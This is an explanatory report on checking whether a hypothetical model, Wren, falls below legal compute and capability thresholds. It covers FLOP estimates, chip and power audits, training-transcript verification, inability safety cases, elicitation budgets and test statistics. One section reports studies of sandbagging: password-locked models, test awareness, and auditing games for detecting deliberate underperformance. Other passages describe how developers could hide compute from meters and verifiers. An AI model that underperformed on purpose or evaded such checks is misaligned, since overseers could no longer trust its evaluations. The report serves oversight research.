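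American rules count training compute differently from the EU's. California's SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The Commission's annex does not name reinforcement learning, but the parameter updates it produces clearly count in the EU. Generating the attempts probably counts too, because they are private data that the model produced for its own training. The EU names synthetic data, while Orrick's account of the California definition does not mention it. The former US Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations.

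Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only the compute used in pre-training or also the compute used to improve the model later and to answer queries. A narrow definition is easier to audit, but it gives developers a reason to move work from pre-training to stages the threshold doesn't cover.

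### Wren's total

The developer trained Wren, which has 100 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens. Training took 30 days on 8,192 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the developer measured 40% utilisation. The table shows how the estimate of training compute changes with the assumptions.

| Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Architecture: 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
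| Hardware, at 40% utilisation | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, at 50% utilisation | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 8.4 × 10^24 plus the permitted 30% error | 1.09 × 10^25 |
| 8.4 × 10^24 plus 10 trillion private synthetic tokens | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The two methods rely on different facts, so their agreement is some evidence that the estimate is correct. If the chips had run at 50%, they would have performed 2.1 × 10^24 operations that Wren's design and training data don't explain, and an auditor could ask what those operations were for. But an outsider who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed 50% as the Commission does in its examples, would conclude that Wren was above the threshold.

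The Commission requires a developer's estimate to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its assumptions and their uncertainty. The Commission compares the estimate with the threshold without asking developers to add the margin first. Wren's developer could therefore report an estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 in good faith before training, for a model that ends up at 1.09 × 10^25. For a model to stay under the 10^25 threshold even with the largest allowed error, the estimate has to be below about 7.7 × 10^24.

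The allowance makes sense before training, when the developer has only a plan, but much less sense afterwards, when it has logs. Wren's developer would have to watch its running total closely, because fewer than six more days of training at the same rate would take the total past 10^25.

Synthetic data can do the same without a longer training run. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so a model of Wren's size would use 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of them, Wren's training data would contain one trillion synthetic tokens, and nobody could tell from the data that another nine trillion had been generated.

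None of this changes whether Wren falls below the American threshold of 10^26. At 8.4 × 10^24, Wren is at about 8% of the threshold, and every figure in the table is well below it.

### Bills, chip records and power

If a developer rents its chips, an outsider can first check a hardware estimate against the cloud company's invoices, which should show how many chips the developer used, of what type and for how long. The cluster's scheduler log, which records which jobs ran on which machines, should show how many of those hours went to training. Both records already exist, so the check takes little extra work. The cloud company also has less reason than the developer to falsify its figures. A developer with its own data centre has no such outside record, and in either case the developer may control the scheduler log.

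Even perfect records of this kind establish only N and L. At full speed, Wren's chips could have performed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so Wren is below the threshold only if utilisation was under about 48%, which the bills don't show. An auditor would need performance measurements from the training run, or the architecture estimate, to determine whether Wren is below the threshold.

Power readings are harder to falsify because an inspector can fit a meter outside the machines. Kimpson and colleagues tried to establish how much hidden computation an inspector could rule out with such a meter. The developer declares its work, and the inspector checks whether the energy used is consistent with it. However, the energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and the numbers being multiplied. On an A100, 16-bit arithmetic took from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.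 The inspector cannot see the actual energy per operation, so they have to accept any total that the declared work could have used. A developer can therefore do its declared work at the low end of the range and use the remaining energy for undeclared computation.

Kimpson and colleagues express potential hidden work as a fraction of the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. For a meter combined with a check on the number format, they calculated an upper limit of 1.16, which can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. They also ran schedules that hid as much as 0.41 while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

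The limit fell to 0.059 only if the inspector re-ran the declared work on similar hardware and knew the clock speed at which the original chips ran, which no deployable method can yet establish. Kimpson and colleagues also had to assume that the hidden work resembled one of two workloads they had measured, and that the chip was never cold. They took all their measurements on one model of chip, using its own energy counter.

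If the same fractions held for Wren's cluster, which nobody has tested, the strictest limit would allow about 1.2 × 10^24 hidden operations, keeping Wren's total just below 10^25. Without the extra conditions, the limit would allow hidden operations of more than twice the threshold. A meter also counts recomputation, evaluations and other computation that the Commission lets developers exclude, so even an accurate reading would not directly give the legal total.

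### Matching the weights to a training record

Some researchers instead start from the finished weights and try to establish what training produced them. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It also records which data led to each checkpoint, signatures of those data, and details such as the model's architecture and the optimiser that updated it. A verifier repeats the training between selected checkpoints and checks whether the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. An exact match is impossible because hardware introduces small random differences.

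The method was developed in response to ownership disputes, in which someone falsely claims to have trained a model. A developer that falsely claims to be below a threshold has the opposite motive, to understate how much training it did. Evidence that the declared training happened exposes a false ownership claim, but it is not enough to expose a false below-threshold claim because it does not rule out undeclared training.

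In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close this gap. They wanted a verifier to be able to check that a developer trained on the data it declared and no substantial amount of anything else. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then applies several tests.

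One check on where training began requires the developer to calculate a random seed from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated order, which makes it very hard for a developer to finish training and then find an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights. The seed also stops the developer from passing off partly trained weights as a random starting point.

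Another test relies on memorisation. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the transcript is honest, M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the passage's place in the data. Verifiers can also look for checkpoints between which the weights moved suspiciously far, and retrain those segments.

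The memorisation and ordering tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run when the verifier samples 1% of the data. Retraining segments takes additional compute and requires hardware that can reproduce the run. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6 · P · D formula, less than a millionth of Wren's total. Choi and colleagues also found the memorisation effect in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to a billion parameters, and the effect was clearer in larger models.

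For a claim about compute, the dangerous form of cheating is training on undeclared extra data. The memorisation test cannot detect this because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to a single segment, the test missed it, but the weights changed noticeably more than in other segments, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest addition within a few segments.

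That weakness is less serious here than it would be for a claim that a model never saw data on pathogens. To reach 10^25 FLOP, Wren's developer would have to hide extra training equal to about 19% of what it declared. Retraining almost any segment would reveal the extra training if it were spread evenly over the run, and the weights would probably move suspiciously far if it were concentrated in a few segments. The developer would have a better chance if it used a lower learning rate than it reported, which would make each update smaller and might disguise the extra ones. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this without damaging the model.

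*SciCheck* (2026) addresses how to store so many checkpoints and how to choose segments that the developer cannot prepare for. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes a short cryptographic summary that commits it to the checkpoints it has saved. After the summary is published, a random draw determines which segments the verifier will repeat, and the developer can delete the checkpoints not needed for those segments.

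The number of segments to repeat depends on how few false segments the verifier wants to be able to detect. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments. If 100 are false, repeating 22 at random gives a 90% chance of catching at least one and uses 2.2% of the training compute. If only 10 are false, the verifier needs to repeat 205 for the same chance, about a fifth of the run.

A bigger gap is that the method of Choi and colleagues cannot cover reinforcement learning, which California expressly counts toward training compute. The method requires the developer to fix its data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces data as it trains.

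Developers also have commercial reasons to object, since the verifier would receive their data, code and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the verifier re-run parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, where it could check practically any property of the training. Cryptographic proofs could in principle make re-running unnecessary, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they are still too costly and hard to use for routine training of large models.

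### Work that leaves no record

Suppose a verifier confirms that Wren started from the weights generated from its seed, that each checkpoint leads to the next, and that the last checkpoint is identical to the model on sale. The developer then has little opportunity to hide updates to Wren's parameters, no matter how many other data centres it owns, because those updates would have changed the weights.

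This does not account for private synthetic data, which the Commission also counts. Generating text leaves the generating model's weights unchanged, and discarded text never reaches Wren, so the transcript would contain only the samples the developer kept. A company that serves a chatbot to customers also generates large amounts of text with the same chips and the same kind of computation, so an inspector who measured all of it would still have to find out which part was for training.

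To rule out such work, an outsider has to account for the chips as well as the weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system in which each chip's firmware would save a fingerprint of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains each fingerprint. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering.

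To catch a run with probability p, inspectors need to sample about log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) chips, where q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating fingerprint. A company with 100,000 H100s would need nearly 4% of them to complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved one by the end, which makes q about 3.6%. By Shavit's figures, inspectors would need to sample 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days, for a 90% chance of detection.

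Shavit estimated that runs of this size would require 232 inspectors worldwide, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector per year.

His guarantee covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A model that finishes just above the limit spends almost no time above it, so a chip is unlikely to save a fingerprint then. To check a model like Wren, inspectors would have to start looking at half the threshold and rely on the transcripts to determine the exact total.

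Several parts of the proposed system do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fingerprinting on the chip as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to stay outside the system, and the guarantee would cover only those the owner submits to monitoring. Chips sold before the system began would also be outside it, and their combined computing power would set a minimum size for the training runs it can detect.

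Records of chips and records of training can support each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines partial re-running of training with an account of all the compute a developer controls. A developer that cannot use chips unobserved has less compute for undeclared work and for forging a convincing training transcript.

The account is reliable only if the list of chips is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first part to fail as the relevant amount of compute shrinks. They think governments could track new chips, because a handful of companies control key steps in production. Existing chips are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their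 owners, but has located facilities for only about 15% of the total. Satellites reliably find data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to miss some smaller ones.

Wren's 8,192 chips would be under that level. A developer willing to train for a year would need only about 800 H100s at 40% utilisation to reach the same 10^25 FLOP, and could divide the work among several buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that heat and electricity use would not reveal sites small enough to fall below a regulator's monitoring threshold, so inspectors would have to rely on network traffic and visits. If they found one site, they might still be unable to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

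Current law requires almost none of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no regime it considered had an independent technical way to verify a reported figure or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all relevant training.

How much an omission matters depends on how far the estimate is below the threshold. Wren's developer could be wrong about its claim if it left out less than a week's work on its own cluster. A developer that reports 10^24 FLOP would have to leave out nine times as much work as it declared to reach the threshold. Ordinary billing records would probably expose an omission of that size, unless the developer used chips the auditor didn't know about.

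## Testing the model itself

A complete record of a model's training shows how much compute went into it, but not what the model can do. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability usually has to test for it. Nobody can safely ask a model to build a real bioweapon or attack a real power grid, so the developer has to argue from results on safer tasks, usually with an inability argument.

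### The premises of an inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, and six British industries use them. The simplest kind is the inability argument, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues put into its standard form in *Safety Cases* (2024).

In slightly condensed form, the premises are:

1. A red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers, has identified the strategies that could lead to the harm, and is about as good at this as real attackers.
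2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do such tasks.
5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.

A developer can support the list of strategies by citing past attacks, published research and the advice of outside experts. The list will never be complete, but Clymer and colleagues ask only that the red team be competitive with the attackers it imitates. The developer therefore has to specify who those attackers are and what resources and motivation they have. The premise fails if attackers find an approach that the red team missed. One likely source of such approaches is better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and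 work through a task in steps.

A proxy task is useful only if failing it rules out the harm. One proposed task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A model that can't do this would probably struggle to earn money and sustain itself on the internet. However, failing the task doesn't show this if a human accomplice could open the account for the model. Developers can support their choice of tasks with expert judgement and with trials in which people of known skill attempt them.

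The evidence consists of a failed test and a record of how the developer tried to make the model succeed. For example, testers can do the proxy tasks themselves and fine-tune the model on what they did. The result is worthless as evidence if the model failed because of a software bug or a refusal.

Clymer and colleagues thought the best available method in 2024 was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. They had less confidence in reinforcement learning, because it only strengthens successful behaviour that the model happens to try. Supervised fine-tuning can also miss an ability, for example if there are too few examples or if the model would have succeeded with a different approach from the one they show. Clymer and colleagues thought researchers did not yet understand well when supervised fine-tuning works.

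Whether the model will keep failing depends on what people can do to it after release. A developer that keeps the weights secure can retest the model and withdraw it, but one that publishes them can't, so it has to show in advance that the model is far from having the ability.

Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could provide strong evidence of safety, but would stop working as models became more capable. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably do some of the dangerous tasks too.

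### From a threat to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides this into claims about conventional and novel attacks. Developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. For conventional attacks, it specifies combinations of attacker, method and target. Developers should test at least the easiest harmful combinations, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

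One of these combinations is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

The developer then replaces this claim with claims about two sets of tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the contestant must retrieve a string of text hidden in a computer system. These are easy to grade because the contestant either produces the string or doesn't. A CTF challenge also has a solution by design, while a real target may have no flaw that the attacker can find. This probably makes CTFs easier than real attacks in at least one respect, and an inability argument depends on the test tasks being easier.

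The developer should base the scores that count as dangerous on trials in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only an internet search. The developer also has to choose whether to test the model alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as a chatbot used by human volunteers. Trials with volunteers measure most directly how much the model helps people, but they are expensive. Automated tests cover attackers who build an agent on top of the model, which may let them do more than they could by asking a chatbot for advice.

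Suppose non-experts solve 5% of the flaw-finding tasks and apprentices solve 40%, while Wren solves 15% with an evaluator's hints. If Wren also scores well below the apprentices on exploitation, the developer has most of the evidence it needs for this branch. It still has to show that the evaluators brought out Wren's full ability, and then repeat the analysis for other attackers and methods.

Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which they call *defeaters*. A developer eager to release its model has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, and a state may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators do. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks, working with national cyber authorities, and setting the score that counts as dangerous conservatively low.

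Their template treats each claim as simply true or false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, revised part of it by assigning probabilities. They took a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the developer multiplies their probabilities together, so it needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall:

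0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each of the seven components, total confidence would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to find 99.3% confidence in each component very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more components. The problem may be less severe if a developer can support the same claim with several different lines of evidence.

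Companies use several versions of the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a *bottleneck assessment*, which is essentially a test with proxy tasks. Experts identify an ability that attackers lack, such as laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. If it can, or if nobody can identify a remaining bottleneck, the developer may simulate a large part of the attack, for example by having novices carry out a harmless version of the main steps with and without the model. The simulation doesn't depend on experts having chosen the right bottleneck, but it takes longer and needs enough participants to detect a real difference.

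### What the EU expects of a test

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) turns much of this into commitments for developers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not on the Commission's list, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to models with systemic risk, so it does not set the standard for removing a model from that category. A provider could still use tests of this quality for that purpose.

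Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have three properties:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the setting of the test. Evidence for it includes a large enough sample, measures to keep test questions out of the training data, and repeated runs under different conditions.
- *External validity* means that the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real world.
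- *Reproducibility* means that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Elicitation must be at least state of the art, match what likely misusers could achieve, and reflect the tools and software that the provider expects customers to use with the model. The *Code of Practice* does not specify a budget for these misusers, but in its rules on protecting models from theft, it describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Evaluators who spend a few hundred dollars would fall well short of such an attacker.

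Companies' own policies can be vague on the same point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for its commitment to match attackers' elicitation. The developer promised to account for the resources attackers would have but did not say what it assumed those resources were.

The evaluators must have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, including a "helpful-only" version if there is one, so that they don't mistake refusals for inability. They also need the results of past evaluations, enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs that lower the score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods.

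Besides running its own tests, a provider must have independent external evaluators test the model. The evaluators can't depend on the provider financially or be under its control, and the provider can't store or analyse their test runs without permission. A provider is exempt from external testing if it can show that the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, but it must then treat the lack of an external test as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

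### How far elicitation moves scores

A model's score can depend heavily on how long the evaluators let it work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain in score over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where the usual budget is a range.

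| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

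The FrontierMath figure is a rough estimate because it comes from 12 problems and has a margin of about 11 points. The gains in software were small partly because the budget less than doubled. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models hardly improved even with over 600 times as many tokens. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction for a small budget and have to measure the effect on each test.

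For cyberattacks, the token budget affects scores enough that a failed test may not show that a model lacks the capability. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, so the evaluators had not found out how well any of them could do. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets and solved harder tasks, so a budget that was adequate for older models may be too small to show what newer ones can do.

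Letting models resubmit answers also raised scores, with average gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25.2 points when evaluators told them whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Cyberattackers often get this feedback right away, because they can see whether an exploit worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may have to wait days to learn whether a step succeeded. An evaluator who gives a model one attempt and no feedback is therefore probably underestimating cyber risk by more than biological risk.

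McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and consider their results a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), less than $36 of compute improved an agent's performance on a set of CTF tasks by more than 40%. Repeatedly refining the prompt was the most effective method. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, another set of CTF tasks, rose steadily with the amount spent on each task. On the study's defensive tasks, which involved searching security logs, the strongest models came close to their best performance within about 20 tool calls.

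Scaffolding can make a weaker model perform more like a stronger one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolding for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for tasks about what other people believe and intend. The small model's score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average, although it still struggled with the most complicated cases of deception. These tasks are very different from cyberattacks, but the result suggests that Wren's developer should also test Wren with scaffolding written by the larger Heron.

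According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found in 2024 that, on some tasks, elicitation mattered much more than model version. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets and describe exactly how they ran the test.

### Whether fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability

More tokens and better tools help a model that is attempting the task. Developers use fine-tuning partly to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show when prompted. To measure how well fine-tuning does this, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

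In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in small open models, while keeping a way to measure what each could really do. They then tried to recover the abilities through fine-tuning. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred demonstrations.

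The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. If many of them were wrong, the model stayed below its full ability no matter how many the researchers used. When the researchers lacked good demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, although it still needed reasonable examples to start from.

This supports the premise that fine-tuning brings out ability, but mainly for tasks that someone can demonstrate well. Experts can show Wren how to solve CTF challenges, but they may have little to teach a model that is better at the task than they are. The premise is therefore weakest for frontier models.

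Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, in which case the score afterwards overstates what the model could do before. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can do the same fine-tuning, so the higher score is still the relevant one. If users can only send prompts, the higher score may overstate the risk. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what the model could do with better tools or scaffolding, so a developer has to test those as well.

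### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. By December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues) could cite studies in which frontier models showed awareness that they were being tested, behaved differently as a result, and adjusted their performance to resemble that of weaker systems. A model would need these abilities to sandbag, but having them does not show that any model has sandbagged on a real safety test.

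Researchers from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team had 160 person-hours, as much as one full-time tester would work in 20 business days. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and mislabelling all three normal models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

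Restoring the models' performance was much easier than detecting which ones were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it a poor way to identify sandbaggers. This matters less for a below-threshold claim, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was underperforming on purpose.

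This is encouraging, but Taylor and colleagues warn that models they trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. Their two sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of other tasks did not correct the underperformance, so evaluators need good examples of the specific task they are testing.

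A developer can therefore offer several kinds of assurance, none of them conclusive. The most useful is probably the model's scores after fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, reported for more than one round of training. The developer can also give independent reviewers the full transcripts. It can let them examine the model's internal activity too, although in the experiment this produced false alarms as well as correct ones. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring how performance changes with scale across a model family. If Wren scored far below the trend for smaller and larger models in its family, the developer would have to explain why.

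### From a lower bound to an upper bound

The main objection to such testing is that a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Evaluators can't try every such prompt, so better elicitation raises the lower bound without establishing an upper bound.

Clymer and colleagues reply that evaluators can use easier tasks and require a safety margin. An attacker who can find flaws in real infrastructure without help should be able to tell which of several files contains a flaw. If Wren can't do this even after fine-tuning, it almost certainly can't do the harder task. The evaluators could still be wrong about the easier task, but if Wren were dangerous, they would have missed a very large amount of ability, and a clumsy prompt is unlikely to cause an error that large.

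The same reasoning works with scores. Let s be the measured score, T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous, and g the most that attackers could plausibly add through better elicitation. The test supports the below-threshold claim if

s + g < T

Wren scored 15% on the flaw-finding tasks and apprentices scored 40%, so the claim holds if g is under 25 points. Evaluators can estimate part of g from how fast the score was still rising at the end of the test. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this as

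(score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

which gives the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If Wren scored 12% at half the budget, its score was rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, attackers would need about 300 times the evaluators' budget to gain 25 points. If the evaluators spent $20 on each task, the attackers would have to spend about $6,000, which a serious criminal group could easily afford. The margin looked comfortable in points but is rather small in money. If Wren's score had been rising by only one point per tenfold increase, no realistic amount of extra compute would have closed the gap.

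This estimate covers only extra compute and assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate, which it may not. Better tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning could raise the score further, so the developer needs to leave a margin for them. The developer also needs to allow for chance, since a score from a small number of attempts may be too low by luck.

Using easier tasks also has a weakness, because tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. A model may fail a task that looks simple and succeed at a harder one by a different route. Evaluators can check for this by testing many models on both the easy and the hard tasks. If the models that solve the hard tasks nearly always solve the easy ones too, failing the easy ones is good evidence that a model can't do the hard ones. This check relies on results from other models, so even a direct test of Wren depends partly on category-level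 evidence.

A developer also cannot use this reply once its model starts passing the easier tasks. Evaluators must then use harder and more realistic tests, with less room for error, even though a pass does not show that the model is dangerous. The most capable models have already reached this point for cyberattacks. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The developer of such a model would find it very hard to argue that it is too weak to help an attacker, and would have to rely on safeguards instead.

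## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent

A model can score too low on a test by luck. A model with a 1% success rate on a proxy task would fail 59 times in a row more often than not, so 59 straight failures by Wren don't show that it can't do the task. To allow for chance, Wren's developer has to claim instead that its true success rate is below a specific number.

### The zero-success rule

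Let p be the true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if evaluators repeated the test forever with the same prompts, tools and token budget. Let p₀ be the lowest rate that would count as having the capability. The developer starts by assuming Wren is at or above the threshold (p ≥ p₀) and rejects this assumption only if the test results would be very unlikely under it.

If the attempts are independent, a model with a success rate of p₀ fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p₀)^n. By scientific convention, the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing such a model by mistake:

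(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

A model with a higher success rate is even less likely to fail every time, so the 5% limit covers it too.

| Threshold rate p₀ | Attempts needed, all failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required number of failed attempts is close to 3/p₀, because ln 0.05 is about −3. By the same arithmetic, after n failures and no successes, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends publishing this upper bound instead of saying only that nothing harmful happened. For 520 failed attempts, the bound is 0.57%.

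If some attempts succeed, the developer can calculate the bounds with an exact method called the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interval's lower bound often stays at zero, because raising it takes a very large number of samples when the success probability p is small. A developer who sees no successes therefore can't tell whether the model never succeeds or rarely does.

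The probability that a cleared model is dangerous depends on how likely that was before the test, so the 5% is not that probability either. Suppose half of all models like Wren succeed 5% of the time and the other half 1%. About 8% of the models that pass the 59-attempt test would come from the more capable half. If only one model in ten had the higher rate, the figure would be about 1%.

### Weak models that fail the test

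The zero-success rule limits false negatives but not false positives. If p₀ is 5% and Wren's true success rate is 1%, Wren passes with probability 0.99^59, or about 55%. The developer would fail to clear a model well below the threshold nearly half the time.

It can improve the odds by running a longer test and allowing a few successes. With one success allowed, the condition becomes

(1 − p₀)^n + n · p₀ · (1 − p₀)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

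and n rises from 59 to 93. The table shows the effect of allowing more successes when p₀ is 5%.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans 59 attempts, sees one success, and then runs 34 more to use the second row. A model at the threshold then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing to about 7.5%.

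### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. If a model were exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and each test independently had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance would be about 40%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, and the developer needs 104 clean attempts per capability instead of 59. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that this correction is stricter than necessary when the results are strongly correlated, as they might well be if one model attempts ten related cyber tasks. The Holm procedure is slightly more complicated but always at least as good. It applies the 0.5% standard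 only to the clearest result, a slightly looser one to the next, and so on down to 5%. A developer that set the number of attempts in each test to match these standards would need 883 clean attempts in total instead of 1,040.

The developer needs a correction if it publishes ten separate findings and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. It doesn't need one if it claims only that Wren is below all ten thresholds. If Wren were above even one threshold, it would have to pass that threshold's test by luck for the developer to make this claim, and the chance of that is already at most 5%.

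False positives are the bigger problem for a claim about all ten capabilities. A model with a 1% success rate on each would have only about a 0.3% chance of passing ten 59-attempt tests that allow no successes. For a 90% chance, it would need a success rate of about 0.02% on each. A developer with many capabilities to test should therefore plan longer tests that allow some successes.

### Stopping early

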